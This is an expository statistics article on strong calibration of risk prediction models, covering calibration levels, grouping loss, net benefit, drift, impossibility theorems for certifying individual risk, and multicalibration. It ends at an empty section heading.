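# Strong calibration: matching each individual's true risk, its relation to fairness, and its use in detecting drift

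## Predicted risk, true risk and the levels of calibration

A risk prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses recorded facts about a person to estimate the probability that they have a disease or that some event will happen to them. Doctors use such models to estimate, for example, how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant, or how likely a patient is to develop heart disease within ten years. Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a model gives and the rates at which the event occurs. Strong calibration, the strictest version, requires this agreement for every combination of the recorded facts, and therefore in every subgroup that those facts can describe. A model can look well calibrated overall while its predictions are too high or too low for particular kinds of patient, so strong calibration matters to people who audit models for fairness and to people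 who monitor models already in use.

Calibration differs from discrimination, the ability to give higher risks to people who have the event than to people who do not. *Calibration* (2019), an opinion article in *BMC Medicine*, gives the example of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that researchers checked on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. They ranked patients almost equally well, with scores of 0.776 for NICE Framingham and 0.771 for QRISK2-2011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Framingham's predicted risks were too high. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more, they would treat 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using Framingham and 110 using QRISK2.

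### Covariates, risks and residuals

The covariates are the facts recorded about each individual, and x stands for one complete set of their values. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, built models for ovarian tumours from six covariates: the patient's age, the tumour's diameter, its proportion of solid tissue, the level of a blood marker called CA125, whether both ovaries had tumours, and whether the scan showed small projections with blood flow. The predicted risk, p̂(x), is the model's output for a patient with values x. The true risk, p0(x), is the probability of the event among all individuals who share those values.

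A "true risk" describes a group of people, even when a doctor quotes it to one of them. Barreñada and colleagues explain that each person belongs to infinitely many groups with different risks, and which group is used depends on the choice of covariates. This is the reference class problem. If a clinic began to record a seventh covariate, a woman's true risk could change from 0.3 to 0.5 with no change in her tumour.

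A hospital can observe a patient's outcome Y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, but not the patient's true risk. The residual is the outcome minus the predicted risk. For a patient with a predicted risk of 0.2, the residual is either 0.8 or −0.2, and neither is much evidence about whether 0.2 was right. The mean residual across many patients with the same covariates x is more informative, because it settles near p0(x) − p̂(x), the true risk minus the predicted risk. A mean of 0.1 therefore suggests that the model's predicted risks are about 0.1 too low for such patients.

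### Four levels

In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016), Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues arranged the competing meanings of "calibrated" into four levels, each implying those below it.

Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall event rate. Models in real use can fail to meet even this requirement. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, tested ADNEX, which predicts the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Of these, 434 had a malignant tumour, 23% more than the sum of the model's predicted risks.

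Weak calibration adds a condition on how spread out the risks are. To check it, a statistician converts each predicted risk to its log odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and fits this line to the observed outcomes:

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b · logit p̂(x)

The model is weakly calibrated if the slope b is 1 and the intercept a, estimated with the slope held at 1, is 0. A slope below 1 means that the predicted risks are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low. Building a model on too few patients usually causes this. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, with a confidence interval that included 1, and an intercept of 0.81. Its predicted risks therefore had roughly the right spread but were too low.

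Weak calibration is a coarse check because it looks at only two numbers, the calibration intercept and slope. A logistic regression fitted in the standard way passes it automatically on the data it was fitted to, however badly it handles the covariates. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients whose outcome depended on a strong interaction between two covariates, then fitted a model that left the interaction out. The model's intercept and slope were perfect, and only a flexible curve of event rate against predicted risk showed the error.

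That curve is used to assess the next level, moderate calibration, which is what most people mean by "calibration". A model is moderately calibrated if, among all patients given the same predicted risk, the event occurs at that rate. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | p̂(X) = r) = r for every value r that the model gives. For example, of the patients with a predicted risk of 25%, one in four has the disease.

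Strong calibration conditions on the covariates themselves, requiring p̂(x) = p0(x) for every x. Because exact equality is demanding, *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2023) allows a tolerance δ and considers the model poorly calibrated only for patients with |p̂(x) − p0(x)| > δ. The requirement depends on which covariates are included in x. A model can meet it even if some unrecorded variable would split patients with the same x into a high-risk and a low-risk half, but the test becomes harder if an auditor adds that variable to x.

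### Four types of patient

Suppose a hospital's patients fall into four equally common types, and the covariates are enough to tell the types apart. A model gives the first two types one risk and the last two another:

| Patient type | True risk | Predicted risk | True minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.1 |

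With 100 patients of each type, the 200 patients with a predicted risk of 0.2 have 10 + 30 = 40 events on average, or 20%, and the 200 with a predicted risk of 0.6 have 50 + 70 = 120, or 60%. The model is therefore moderately calibrated, which implies that it is also weakly calibrated and calibrated in the mean. Its calibration plot is perfect, but the predicted risk is off by 0.1 for every patient. With a tolerance of 0.1, the model just passes as strongly calibrated, and with a tolerance of 0.05, it fails for every patient.

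Other predictions for the same patients can meet a lower level of calibration without matching each patient's true risk. A model that gives 0.1 to types A and B and 0.7 to types C and D still averages 0.4, the overall event rate, so it has mean calibration. But the event rates in its two groups remain 0.2 and 0.6, and the calibration slope is about 0.59, which means the predicted risks are far too extreme. A model that gives 0.4 to everybody is moderately calibrated, because 40% of the patients have the event, but it cannot tell patients apart. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (Gatti, 2026) gives an example that amounts to three types of insurance customer, whose true average claims are 2, 6 and 10. Half of the customers are of the first type and a quarter are of each of the others. Predicting 2, 8 and 8 gives moderate calibration, as does predicting 5 for all of them, but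 only predicting 2, 6 and 10 gives strong calibration.

Errors of this kind can occur without a contrived model. In a simulation with 10 million patients, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues took a correct logistic formula and made two of its four coefficients too large and the other two too small. The resulting calibration curve lay exactly on the diagonal, but the event rates for individual covariate combinations were scattered on both sides of it.

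The name for this gap between the moderate and the strong level is grouping loss. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, define it through a decomposition of measures such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome. Write c for the event rate among all patients who receive the same predicted risk. Then

expected Brier score = E[(p̂ − c)²] + E[(c − p0)²] + E[p0(1 − p0)]

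The first term is the calibration loss, which is zero for any moderately calibrated model. The second is the grouping loss, the variation in true risk among people with the same prediction. The third is the chance variation in outcomes that no model using these covariates could remove. For the model in the table, the terms are 0, 0.01 and 0.19, which add up to 0.20. For the model that gives everyone 0.4, they are 0, 0.05 and 0.19, which add up to 0.24. Both models look well calibrated on a calibration plot, but the Brier score ranks them correctly. The score doesn't show how much of the 0.20 is avoidable, because the last two terms both depend on true risks that nobody sees. The grouping loss can be large. Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe a calibrated cancer model that assigns a risk of 60% to a group in which everyone in one part has cancer and another part has a rate of 20%.

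Different fields use these terms differently. Gatti calls the moderate level "auto-calibration" and notes that other authors call it "mean-calibration", although mean calibration is the lowest of Van Calster's levels. Feng and colleagues use "moderate" for calibration within a few predefined subgroups. In research on classifiers with many possible classes, some authors use "strong calibration" for a condition on the whole list of predicted probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe that condition as the strongest definition in the multi-class setting, but it groups people by their predictions and so belongs to the moderate level. "Individual calibration" is a near synonym of strong calibration as defined here. Because the terms vary, it helps to check whether a paper conditions the event rate on the prediction or on the covariates.

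### The case against demanding the strong level

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues defined the strong level and, in the same paper, advised researchers not to pursue it. They granted that it would be the right goal in principle, because accurate risks for each kind of patient lead to better decisions. Their first objection was that it is unrealistic. The model would need the correct mathematical form, which is unknown and may not exist. It would also need to include every nonlinear effect and interaction among the covariates, which is infeasible when some of them are continuous. Even if the form is right, coefficients estimated from a finite sample tend to produce risks that are too extreme. Errors in measuring the covariates also bias the coefficients, and this bias may differ between clinics.

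Their simulations support this, even under conditions that favored the model. Its formula had the correct form, and it used only four covariates with three values each, giving 81 combinations. A model built on 100 patients estimated one coefficient as −0.12 instead of the true 0.21, and another as 0.74 instead of 0.37. With 10,000 patients, the estimates were close to the true values. But in a new sample of 10,000, the event rates for the 81 combinations still differed from the predicted risks, partly because so few patients had each combination. The match was near perfect only with 10 million patients to build the model and another 10 million to check it.

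The other complaint is that aiming for strong calibration leads to worse predictions for new patients. A researcher who tries to get every covariate combination right will keep adding terms, and on a data set of ordinary size those terms fit noise. Simple models that reach moderate calibration are easier to build and explain, and the authors consider them good enough. This view has become common. Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2024) repeat it in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, where they propose a test for moderate calibration.

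Moderate calibration is easier to achieve than strong calibration, but a few thousand patients do not guarantee it. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) simulated patients with known true risks and counted how often models met numerical criteria for weak and moderate calibration. Weak calibration required an average predicted risk within 0.01 of the truth, and an intercept and slope each within 0.1 of their ideal values (with a tighter limit on the average when the event was rare). When trained on 3,000 patients, a penalised logistic regression and two of the study's three pretrained neural networks met this standard in 63% to 83% of samples at event rates of 10% and 30%, but in only 35% to 50% at an event rate of 3%. The third network did much worse. Moderate calibration also required an average gap of at most 0.015 between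 the predicted risk and the true event rate among patients given that prediction, again with a tighter limit for rare events. Only one model met this standard in at least 80% of samples, and it did so in only one of twelve combinations of outcome pattern and event rate.

### What moderate calibration guarantees

The strongest part of Van Calster's case is a theorem. It uses net benefit, a measure of how good the decisions are that follow from a model. Suppose doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is at or above a threshold t. The choice of t expresses a trade-off. With t = 0.25, one patient rightly treated is worth three treated unnecessarily, because the odds of 0.25 are 1 to 3. Net benefit counts accordingly:

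net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) · t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients, a true positive is a treated patient who has the event, and a false positive is a treated patient who does not. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. A model counts as harmful if its net benefit is lower than that of treating nobody or lower than that of treating everybody.

The theorem is that a moderately calibrated model is never harmful, at any threshold t. Weak calibration doesn't guarantee this. Consider all patients with predicted risk r. If the model is moderately calibrated, a fraction r of them have the event, so treating them adds a net benefit of r − (1 − r) · t / (1 − t) per patient. This simplifies to (r − t) / (1 − t), which is positive when r is above t and negative when r is below it. Every group the doctors treat therefore adds net benefit or breaks even, so the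 policy does at least as well as treating nobody. Treating any of the other groups would have reduced net benefit, so the policy also does at least as well as treating everybody.

At a threshold of 0.25, the model recommends treatment for types C and D but not for A and B. Per 400 patients, that gives 120 true positives and 80 false positives, for a net benefit of about 0.233. Treating everybody yields 0.20, so the guarantee holds. But type B patients go untreated even though their true risk of 0.3 is above the threshold. A strongly calibrated model would treat B, C and D, for a net benefit of 0.25. The difference comes entirely from type B patients, because the benefit of treating the 30 in every 100 who have the event outweighs the harm of treating the other 70 unnecessarily.

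The guarantee therefore applies to averages over everyone who shares a prediction. Leaving A and B untreated is right for the two types together, because the gain from not treating type A outweighs the loss from not treating type B. But type B patients would have done better if the hospital had ignored the model and treated everyone. In a comparison by Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, the true model had the highest net benefit, ahead of a recalibrated model that met the moderate standard.

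Barreñada and colleagues, a group that includes Van Calster, argue for accepting it. They trained 59,400 ovarian tumour models that differed in training sample, modelling choices, measurement and hospital. Even with 10,000 training patients, the middle 95% of the risks the models gave a single patient spanned 0.39 on average, although the models ranked patients very well as a group. They conclude that benefit to the population is enough to justify using a model, and that doctors should treat its number as an uncertain statement about a group. This argument is persuasive for a hospital deciding whether to adopt a model, but less so if type B turns out to be, say, older women or patients of one ethnic group, since the errors then fall on the same people every time.

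Official advice has stayed close to the 2016 position. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues examined ADNEX in 2024 guidance from STRATOS, an international initiative on the analysis of observational studies. That guidance still describes strong calibration as "practically unachievable". It adopts the term grouping loss for the gap between moderate and strong calibration, and suggests separate calibration plots for chosen subgroups as a step between the two. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists a calibration plot among the essentials to report, along with measures of ranking and net benefit and a plot of the predicted risks by outcome.

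This is a good argument against aiming for strong calibration when building a model, but a weaker one against using it as a standard for criticising a model that someone else has built. An auditor who finds that the model's risks for type B are too low by 0.1 has learned something useful, even if no model could be right for everybody and no amount of data could show that one was. Feng and colleagues take this approach, asking only whether there is some group for whom the error exceeds the tolerance. Researchers have also looked for requirements between the two levels. The best known is multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration within each of many chosen groups.

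### Drift

Drift is a change that occurs after a model goes into use, either in the mix of patients (how common each combination of covariates is) or in the true risk for given covariates. Here, "drift" without a qualifier means a change in true risk, because only that change can make a correct prediction wrong.

In vitro fertilisation may well have changed in this way. *Calibration* describes a ten-year drive in Europe to transfer fewer embryos at a time, and better methods of freezing them for later use. A couple with the same recorded characteristics may then have a different chance of a live birth from each treatment than in earlier years, and a model fitted to those years will be out of date.

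If only the mix of patients changes, a strongly calibrated model stays calibrated, but a moderately calibrated one may not. Suppose type B becomes three times as common as type A among patients with a predicted risk of 0.2. Of 400 such patients, 100 are now type A, with 10 events, and 300 are type B, with 90 events. The event rate is therefore 25%, although neither the model nor any patient's risk has changed.

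A shift in the overall event rate is therefore poor evidence about which change has occurred. In a real sepsis data set that Ebrahim examined, the event rate was 4.9% in the training population and 19% in the test population, and every model predicted risks that were far too low on average. Refitting the intercept and slope on 500 local patients cut the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 0.12–0.14 to about 0.03. This correction does not require knowing whether the test population had different kinds of patients or similar patients had different risks.

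## Why data cannot certify that a model matches each person's true risk

To confirm that a model is strongly calibrated, an auditor would have to compare its predicted risk with the true risk p0(x) for every combination of covariates. But a person has no single true risk until someone chooses which covariates to use. Even then, a sample often contains at most one person with each combination, and one outcome gives almost no evidence about the true risk for that combination.

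### One person, many true risks

Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, asks what it could mean to speak of "the risk" that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer might use the death rate of people in its records who match Sam on age, sex, smoking, diet, drinking and exercise. Dawid agrees that this figure is useful and calls it an individualized risk. But any list of covariates leaves out something the insurer knows about Sam, so the reference class problem remains.

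Adding covariates to the list does not solve the problem, because each one shrinks the group of people who match Sam, until only Sam is left. Dawid considers whether the death rate might settle at some "deep" risk as covariates are added, and finds no clear reason why it should and little evidence that it does. Even for a coin toss, enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air might push the probability of heads to 0 or 1.

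Two sensible groups can also give different risks for the same person when neither group is more detailed than the other. In Dawid's example, a student named Karl is about to take a Statistics examination. Suppose he fails one in ten of his other examinations, and four in ten students fail Statistics. Both rates are reasonable estimates of his risk of failing, but they differ because they use different information.

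People often quote a group's risk as if it were their own. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid notes that the number seems to come from a genetics company's website, which gave it as the upper end of the risk range for people with a mutation in either of two genes.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) disputes that this is a problem. Different prediction methods can be calibrated on different sets of people, so a user can choose one calibrated on the sets that matter. That is good practical advice for an insurer with a list of groups it cares about, but it doesn't give Sam a single risk, because two methods chosen for different sets may give him different numbers.

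Dawid also tries the opposite route, starting from the forecasts. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a probability of rain every day, using only specified information, such as past weather. A critic can use the same information to pick a set of days, say the Tuesdays that followed two wet days, and compare the average forecast for those days with the fraction on which it rained. Dawid calls the forecasts valid if the two agree in the long run for every set the critic could pick this way. He proved in 1982 that the difference between any two valid sequences of forecasts must shrink to zero as the days go on.

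The forecaster's information determines the risks only in the limit, as the number of days grows without bound. The forecaster could change the forecasts for any finite number of days and the sequence would still be valid, so no single day's probability is fixed. No method can guarantee valid forecasts for every possible sequence of weather. A forecaster who also knew the wind speed would have different valid forecasts. On days when the original forecast was 0.4, the new forecasts would vary but average 0.4.

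Dawid concludes that people should judge forecasts against outcomes, never by their closeness to objective individual risks, because "there are no such things". For a decision such as parole, he suggests that it may be wise to use only a few simple covariates, perhaps named in law. This loses detail but makes it easier to produce valid forecasts. Strong calibration also requires a choice of covariates. Once they are fixed, p0(x) is a definite quantity, and one can ask whether data could show that a model matches it.

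### Two models that disagree

Data can largely settle a disagreement between two models. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) considers two models whose predicted risks differ by more than ε for a fraction α of the population. Its procedure splits these people into two groups according to which model gives them the higher risk. At least one group contains α/2 or more of the population. Within that group, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so the event rate must be at least ε/2 away from one of them. That model is wrong about the group, and the group is large enough for a modest sample to show the error.

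The repair shifts the faulty model's predictions for the whole group by the size of the gap. If the group is a fraction μ of the population and the gap is Δ, this lowers the model's Brier score by μΔ², which here is at least αε²/8. The Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the process must end, and it ends only when the models agree to within ε for all but a fraction α of people. The number of fresh records required grows roughly as 1/(α³ε²) and does not depend on the number of covariates or the complexity of the models.

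The four types of patient from the previous section show that this process can make two models agree without making either correct. Model 1 gives a risk of 0.2 to types A and B and 0.6 to types C and D. Model 2 gives 0.4 to everybody. The event rate is 0.2 among A and B and 0.6 among C and D, so the hospital lowers model 2's predictions for A and B by 0.2 and raises those for C and D by 0.2. Each repair affects half of the patients and improves the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, so together they lower it from 0.24 to 0.20. The models now agree, but both are wrong by 0.1 for every patient, because the true risks for A, B, C and D are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The process would restart only if somebody proposed a model that separated A from B or C from D.

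Roth and colleagues say that they guarantee agreement, not truth. They compare two worlds. In one, the probability of rain is 1/2 every day. In the other, God chose half of the days at random before time began and gave them a probability of 1 and the rest 0. No one could use a record of wet and dry days to tell which world they were in.

Still, the result answers the problem of predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models give the same person very different risks. Much of the work on this problem recommends combining the predictions of many models, according to *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025). Roth and colleagues instead use disagreement between models to find which one is wrong. They argue that multiplicity persists only when modellers restrict themselves to one family of formulas, since a repaired model may fall outside that family.

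The repaired models still disagree about 1% of people, such as the paper's imagined Kasey. The paper acknowledges that its method reveals nothing about Kasey's true probability. Because such people are few, an institution can feasibly send their cases to a panel of experts or give them the more favourable of the two predictions.

### Replacing every risk by 0 or 1

A general proof uses the same idea as the rain example. Suppose a hospital records such detailed covariates that no two patients in a sample share the same values, and its model predicts every patient's risk exactly.

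1. Before anyone collects data, take every possible combination of covariates x and toss a biased coin that gives 1 with probability p0(x). The result becomes the fixed outcome for everybody with that x. In this scrambled world, every true risk is 0 or 1.
2. Draw a sample of n patients from each world. In the original world, a patient with a true risk of 0.2 has the event with probability 0.2. In the scrambled world a coin has already decided the patient's outcome, but it was a coin with the same probability. Because each x occurs only once in the sample, each outcome comes from its own separate coin. Averaged over the coin tosses, the samples from the two worlds have the same distribution.
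3. Take any test that uses the sample to accept or reject the model. It accepts the model as often in the scrambled worlds, on average, as it does in the original world.
4. Some particular set of coin tosses must do at least as well as the average. So there is at least one fixed scrambled world in which the test accepts the model at least as often as it did when the model was perfect. But in that world, a patient with a predicted risk of 0.2 has a true risk of 0 or 1, and the model is off by 0.2 or 0.8.

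So a test that rejects a perfect model 5% of the time will also reject the model in scrambled worlds only 5% of the time, on average. A larger sample doesn't change this as long as all the patients are distinct.

*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) proves a version of this for regression, where the outcome is a number, such as blood pressure, and the forecast for each person is a probability distribution. Individual calibration then means that, among people with the same covariates, the outcome falls below the forecast's 10th percentile 10% of the time, below its median half of the time, and so on. The two main conditions of Proposition 1 are that no single combination of covariates has positive probability, as with continuous measurements, and that the forecaster is deterministic, giving the same forecast whenever the covariates are the same. If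 a procedure, given a random sample, declares such a forecaster individually calibrated with probability κ > 0, then there is another population in which it does so with probability at least κ even though the forecaster is miscalibrated for every person by at least 1/4 on the paper's scale.

The 1/4 comes from the scrambling. If a person's outcome is a fixed number, it always falls at the same percentile of the forecast, but calibration requires outcomes to be spread evenly over all percentiles. The distance from an even spread is measured as the area between two cumulative distribution curves. It is smallest when the outcome always falls at the median, where it is 1/4. Zhao and colleagues also show that no learning algorithm can guarantee an individually calibrated forecaster, because the guarantee would itself be the kind of procedure they proved impossible. They prove a similar result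 for groups, in which a procedure can accept a forecaster that is miscalibrated on a group containing at least half of the population.

A theorem for yes/no outcomes already existed in work dating from 2015. In *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting*, Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017) assume nothing about how the covariates relate to the outcome, which is what "agnostic" means here. They prove that if every covariate combination has a probability below 1/(10n²), where n is the number of records, no test can accept a perfect model more than two thirds of the time and also accept a model with an average error above B/2 less than one third of the time. B is the average of p̂(x) or 1 − p̂(x), whichever is smaller. For a model that gives everybody a risk of 0.2, B is 0.2, so under this condition no test can reliably distinguish a perfect model from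 one that is wrong by more than 0.1 on average.

The condition makes repeats rare. A sample of n records contains fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair matches is under 5%. With 1,000 records, the condition requires each combination to be rarer than one in 10 million.

Gao and colleagues also show that large individual errors can occur in an ordinary model. They generated 20,000 artificial documents, for which they could compute the true probability that each belonged to a topic, and fitted a logistic regression to the words. The model was almost perfectly calibrated by their measure, with an error of 0.008, but its average error for individual documents was 0.127. Predicting the overall rate for every document would have produced an average error of 0.202.

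An auditor who asks for a confidence interval around each person's true risk, instead of a verdict on the model, runs into the same problem. Suppose a method's intervals contain the true risk with a stated probability, on average over people, whatever the population is like. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) shows that if no covariate combination has positive probability, these intervals must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, with at least the same probability. This is because the method cannot tell whether the data came from a scrambled world, where each person's true risk equals their outcome, so its intervals must cover the outcome in case they did.

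Barber's lower bound on the average length of an interval for each person's risk does not depend on the sample size. Suppose everybody's true risk is 0.2. With a million records, a hospital can estimate the overall event rate to within 0.001. But a 95% interval for each person's risk must average at least 0.875 in length, out of a possible 1, even with a billion records.

Barber's proof works for any scrambling that leaves the average risk at each x unchanged, so it does not require patients' outcomes to be fixed without any pattern, which nobody believes they are. For example, among the combinations with a risk of 0.2, the coins could give half a true risk of 0.1 and the other half 0.3, which amounts to scattering types A and B among the patients at random. This milder scrambling is just as impossible to detect.

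A better objection is that nobody could use such a pattern if it existed, because no finite training set would reveal which combinations had the higher risk, so no model could do better on new patients. In practice, the errors that matter follow some pattern in the covariates. The theorems rule out a certificate that covers every kind of error, but they do not show that these patterned errors are undetectable.

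### Repeated covariates and the number of cells

Many covariates are coarse, and patients then do share them. Twenty yes/no covariates divide patients into 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cells. Consider one cell in which the predicted risk is 0.2 and the true risk differs from it by 0.05. An auditor who tests at the 5% level, two-sided, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 500 records

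in that cell. Checking every cell in this way would take about 524 million records, even if patients were spread evenly over the cells. It would also produce about 52,000 false alarms for a perfect model. Reducing the chance of even one false alarm to 5% raises the requirement to about 2,500 records per cell.

Estimating true risk can be easier because patients are never spread evenly across combinations of covariates. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, point out that most combinations, or cells, may be extremely unlikely. The difficulty therefore depends on the effective number of cells, M, meaning the number needed to cover most of the population. They find that the impossibility no longer holds when M is much smaller than n², where n is the sample size. Intervals for the true risk can then shrink as the sample grows, with a shortest possible length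 proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2), even if n is smaller than M and most cells are empty.

Two patients with the same x provide information about the model's error that one patient does not. Their outcomes are independent given x, so the expected product of their residuals is (p0(x) − p̂(x))², the model's squared error. A single patient's squared residual mixes that error with chance variation in the outcome, and nothing can separate the two. Lee and Barber build their intervals from a statistic that, for a cell with exactly two patients, equals the product of their residuals.

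In a sample of 10,000 patients spread evenly over the million cells, only about 48 pairs of patients would share a cell, which is too few to be of much use. A sample of 100,000 would give nearly 4,800 pairs. If the predicted risk were 0.2 in every cell and the true risk 0.25, roughly a quarter of a million patients would be enough to detect that the average squared error was not zero. That is a tiny fraction of 524 million, but the result would be a single average, which would not show which cells had wrong predictions.

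Such pairs are rare when covariates are continuous. The six covariates in the ovarian tumour models of Barreñada and colleagues include age, tumour diameter and CA125 level. If a hospital records these precisely, hardly any two women have the same values.

### Evidence against a model, but no proof for it

Refuting a model is much easier than certifying it. If predicted risk equals true risk for every x, the mean residual is zero, apart from chance, in every group defined by the covariates. A single group with a clear excess of events is therefore evidence against strong calibration. Suppose an auditor picks a group of 400 patients without looking at their outcomes, and all of them have a predicted risk of 0.2. If the model is correct, about 80 of them should have the event, with a standard deviation of 8. If 120 do, the excess is five standard deviations. The auditor can draw this conclusion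 without assuming anything about the shape of p0 or finding two patients who match.

The same reasoning works with a tolerance. If the model is within 0.05 of the true risk for everybody, the group's average risk is at most 0.25, so the expected number of events is at most 100. A count of 120 is still 2.3 standard deviations above that. Tests that search for a miscalibrated subgroup, such as the one by Feng and colleagues, rely on this reasoning. Because the evidence is statistical, a test at the 5% level will reject some good models.

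Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because the result depends on which groups the auditor examined and how many patients were in them. A test that keeps types A and B together cannot detect the error in the model that gives both a risk of 0.2, however many records it uses. A test that separates them may still miss the error. Among 30 patients of type B, the expected number of events is 6 under the model and 9 under the true risk, a difference of less than one and a half standard deviations. A pass therefore means only that there was no strong evidence of error in the groups examined, and it supports no conclusion about other groups.

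The one exception is when there are few cells and many records in each, which lets an auditor bound the error in all of them. With four types of patient and 10,000 records of each, the auditor knows the event rate in every type to within about 0.01. This can show, at a stated level of confidence, that a model's predictions are within a small tolerance of the true risks. It cannot show that the predictions exactly equal the true risks, and the result holds only for these four types.

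Data can also certify weaker properties. Gao and colleagues define calibration error as the largest net difference between predicted and actual events over any range of predicted risks, expressed as a share of all records. They prove that a validation sample estimates this quantity reliably without assumptions about the population. However, the measure can miss errors that cancel within a range.

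The same difficulty arises if an auditor wants the event rate to be right at each separate value of the predicted risk. When predicted risks are continuous, it may be that no two patients have the same one, and the event rate could swing up and down between neighbouring values. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *T-Cal*, find that a test can detect such miscalibration only if the event rate is a sufficiently smooth function of the prediction. So testing even moderate calibration, in its exact form, requires an assumption. This assumption is much easier to accept than the one needed for strong calibration, because it concerns a single number rather than twenty covariates.

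### What smoothness assumptions buy

Scrambled worlds require neighbouring patients to have unrelated risks. If true risk changes only gradually with the covariates, nearly identical patients can substitute for identical ones, and the impossibility no longer holds. *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (2023) states that, without assumptions, the error of any estimation method may shrink arbitrarily slowly, even when outcomes contain no noise. Under mild smoothness conditions, the paper's own method predicts percentiles of each individual's outcome with an error that shrinks at the best possible rate.

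That rate can still be very slow. Barber lists typical rates at which the error in estimated risks falls with the number of records n and the number of covariates d. They imply the following multiples of the sample size to cut the error in half:

| Assumption about true risk | Error shrinks like | 6 covariates | 20 covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| It follows a logistic formula of known form | (d/n)^(1/2) | 4 times | 4 times |
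| It is smooth, with a slope that also changes gradually | n^(−2/(4+d)) | 32 times | 4,096 times |
| It changes at no more than a fixed rate | n^(−1/(2+d)) | 256 times | about 4.2 million times |

The situation is better if the covariates are strongly related. When patients in effect vary along only a few dimensions, the number of those dimensions may replace d.

The smoothness assumption also has to come from outside the data. Lee and Barber note that an analyst can construct intervals that shrink at the matching rate if they know how smooth the true risk is, but not otherwise. A sample cannot confirm the smoothness, because a smooth world and its scrambled versions produce the same samples. Zhao and colleagues also object that such assumptions are hard to verify and become less useful as the number of covariates grows. A certificate based on smoothness is therefore only as good as the medical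 or other reasons for believing that similar patients have similar risks. Those reasons may be strong for age or blood pressure but are weaker for a genetic variant, where a single difference can change the risk a great deal.

### Randomized forecasts

Zhao and colleagues instead allow forecasts to be random. For each forecast, their system draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and uses it to shift the predicted distribution. Training aims to make the actual outcome fall at percentile r of the forecast, so if r is 0.3, the outcome should lie at the 30th percentile. If training achieves this, the outcome is equally likely to fall at any percentile, since r is equally likely to take any value. This holds for each person separately because the randomness comes from the forecaster, not from the other people in the sample.

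One outcome per person is now enough for a check, because the analyst knows r and can see the percentile at which the outcome fell. The analyst can then count how often the two differ by more than some ε. The paper proves that if they rarely differ by much, the forecaster is approximately calibrated for most individuals.

The paper describes an extreme case, a forecaster that ignores the covariates and outputs a normal distribution with an enormous standard deviation c, centred at a random point determined by r. Relative to c, every realistic outcome is close to zero, and the random centre puts zero at percentile r. This forecaster is almost perfectly calibrated for each individual but useless, so the training objective also rewards sharpness, meaning forecasts concentrated near the outcome.

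Averaging many forecasts for the same person removes the randomness but also destroys the guarantee. In the extreme case, the average is a fixed normal distribution centred at zero, with standard deviation c√2. Every outcome falls almost exactly at its median, so none lie below its 25th percentile, where a quarter of them should. The individual error rises from nearly zero to 1/4. Each random forecast was too high or too low, and the forecasts were calibrated because these errors were spread in the right proportions. Averaging leaves a deterministic forecast, to which Proposition 1 applies again.

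In experiments on crime rates in American communities, giving more weight to calibration reduced the error in the worst-calibrated group containing 20% of the test data, but made the forecasts wider. Standard recalibration after training improved calibration on average but had little effect on such groups. Another experiment simulated a bank that approves customers based on their predicted creditworthiness. When customers applied at random, the bank earned less with individually calibrated forecasters than with ordinary ones. When customers applied only if they expected to profit from the bank's mistakes, the individually calibrated forecasters did much better, because they made no consistent mistakes that customers could exploit.

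The method is of little use for the clinical models considered so far. It works best when the covariates almost determine the outcome, so that the uncertainty comes mainly from the model's limitations. When outcomes are noisy, as for patients with a true risk of 0.2, the forecasts have to be very wide. Zhao and colleagues also leave yes/no outcomes to future work, because such outcomes have no natural percentiles. And a hospital that adopted randomized forecasts would have to explain to patients with identical records why their forecasts differed.

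## Multicalibration as a version that can be achieved

An auditor can refute a model on any large group for which it predicts the wrong event rate, but no auditor can examine every group. Multicalibration therefore requires the model to be approximately calibrated only within each group in a chosen collection. The collection can contain many thousands of overlapping groups, and a learning algorithm with enough data can still meet the requirement, however complicated the true risks are.

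### Every individual and every subgroup

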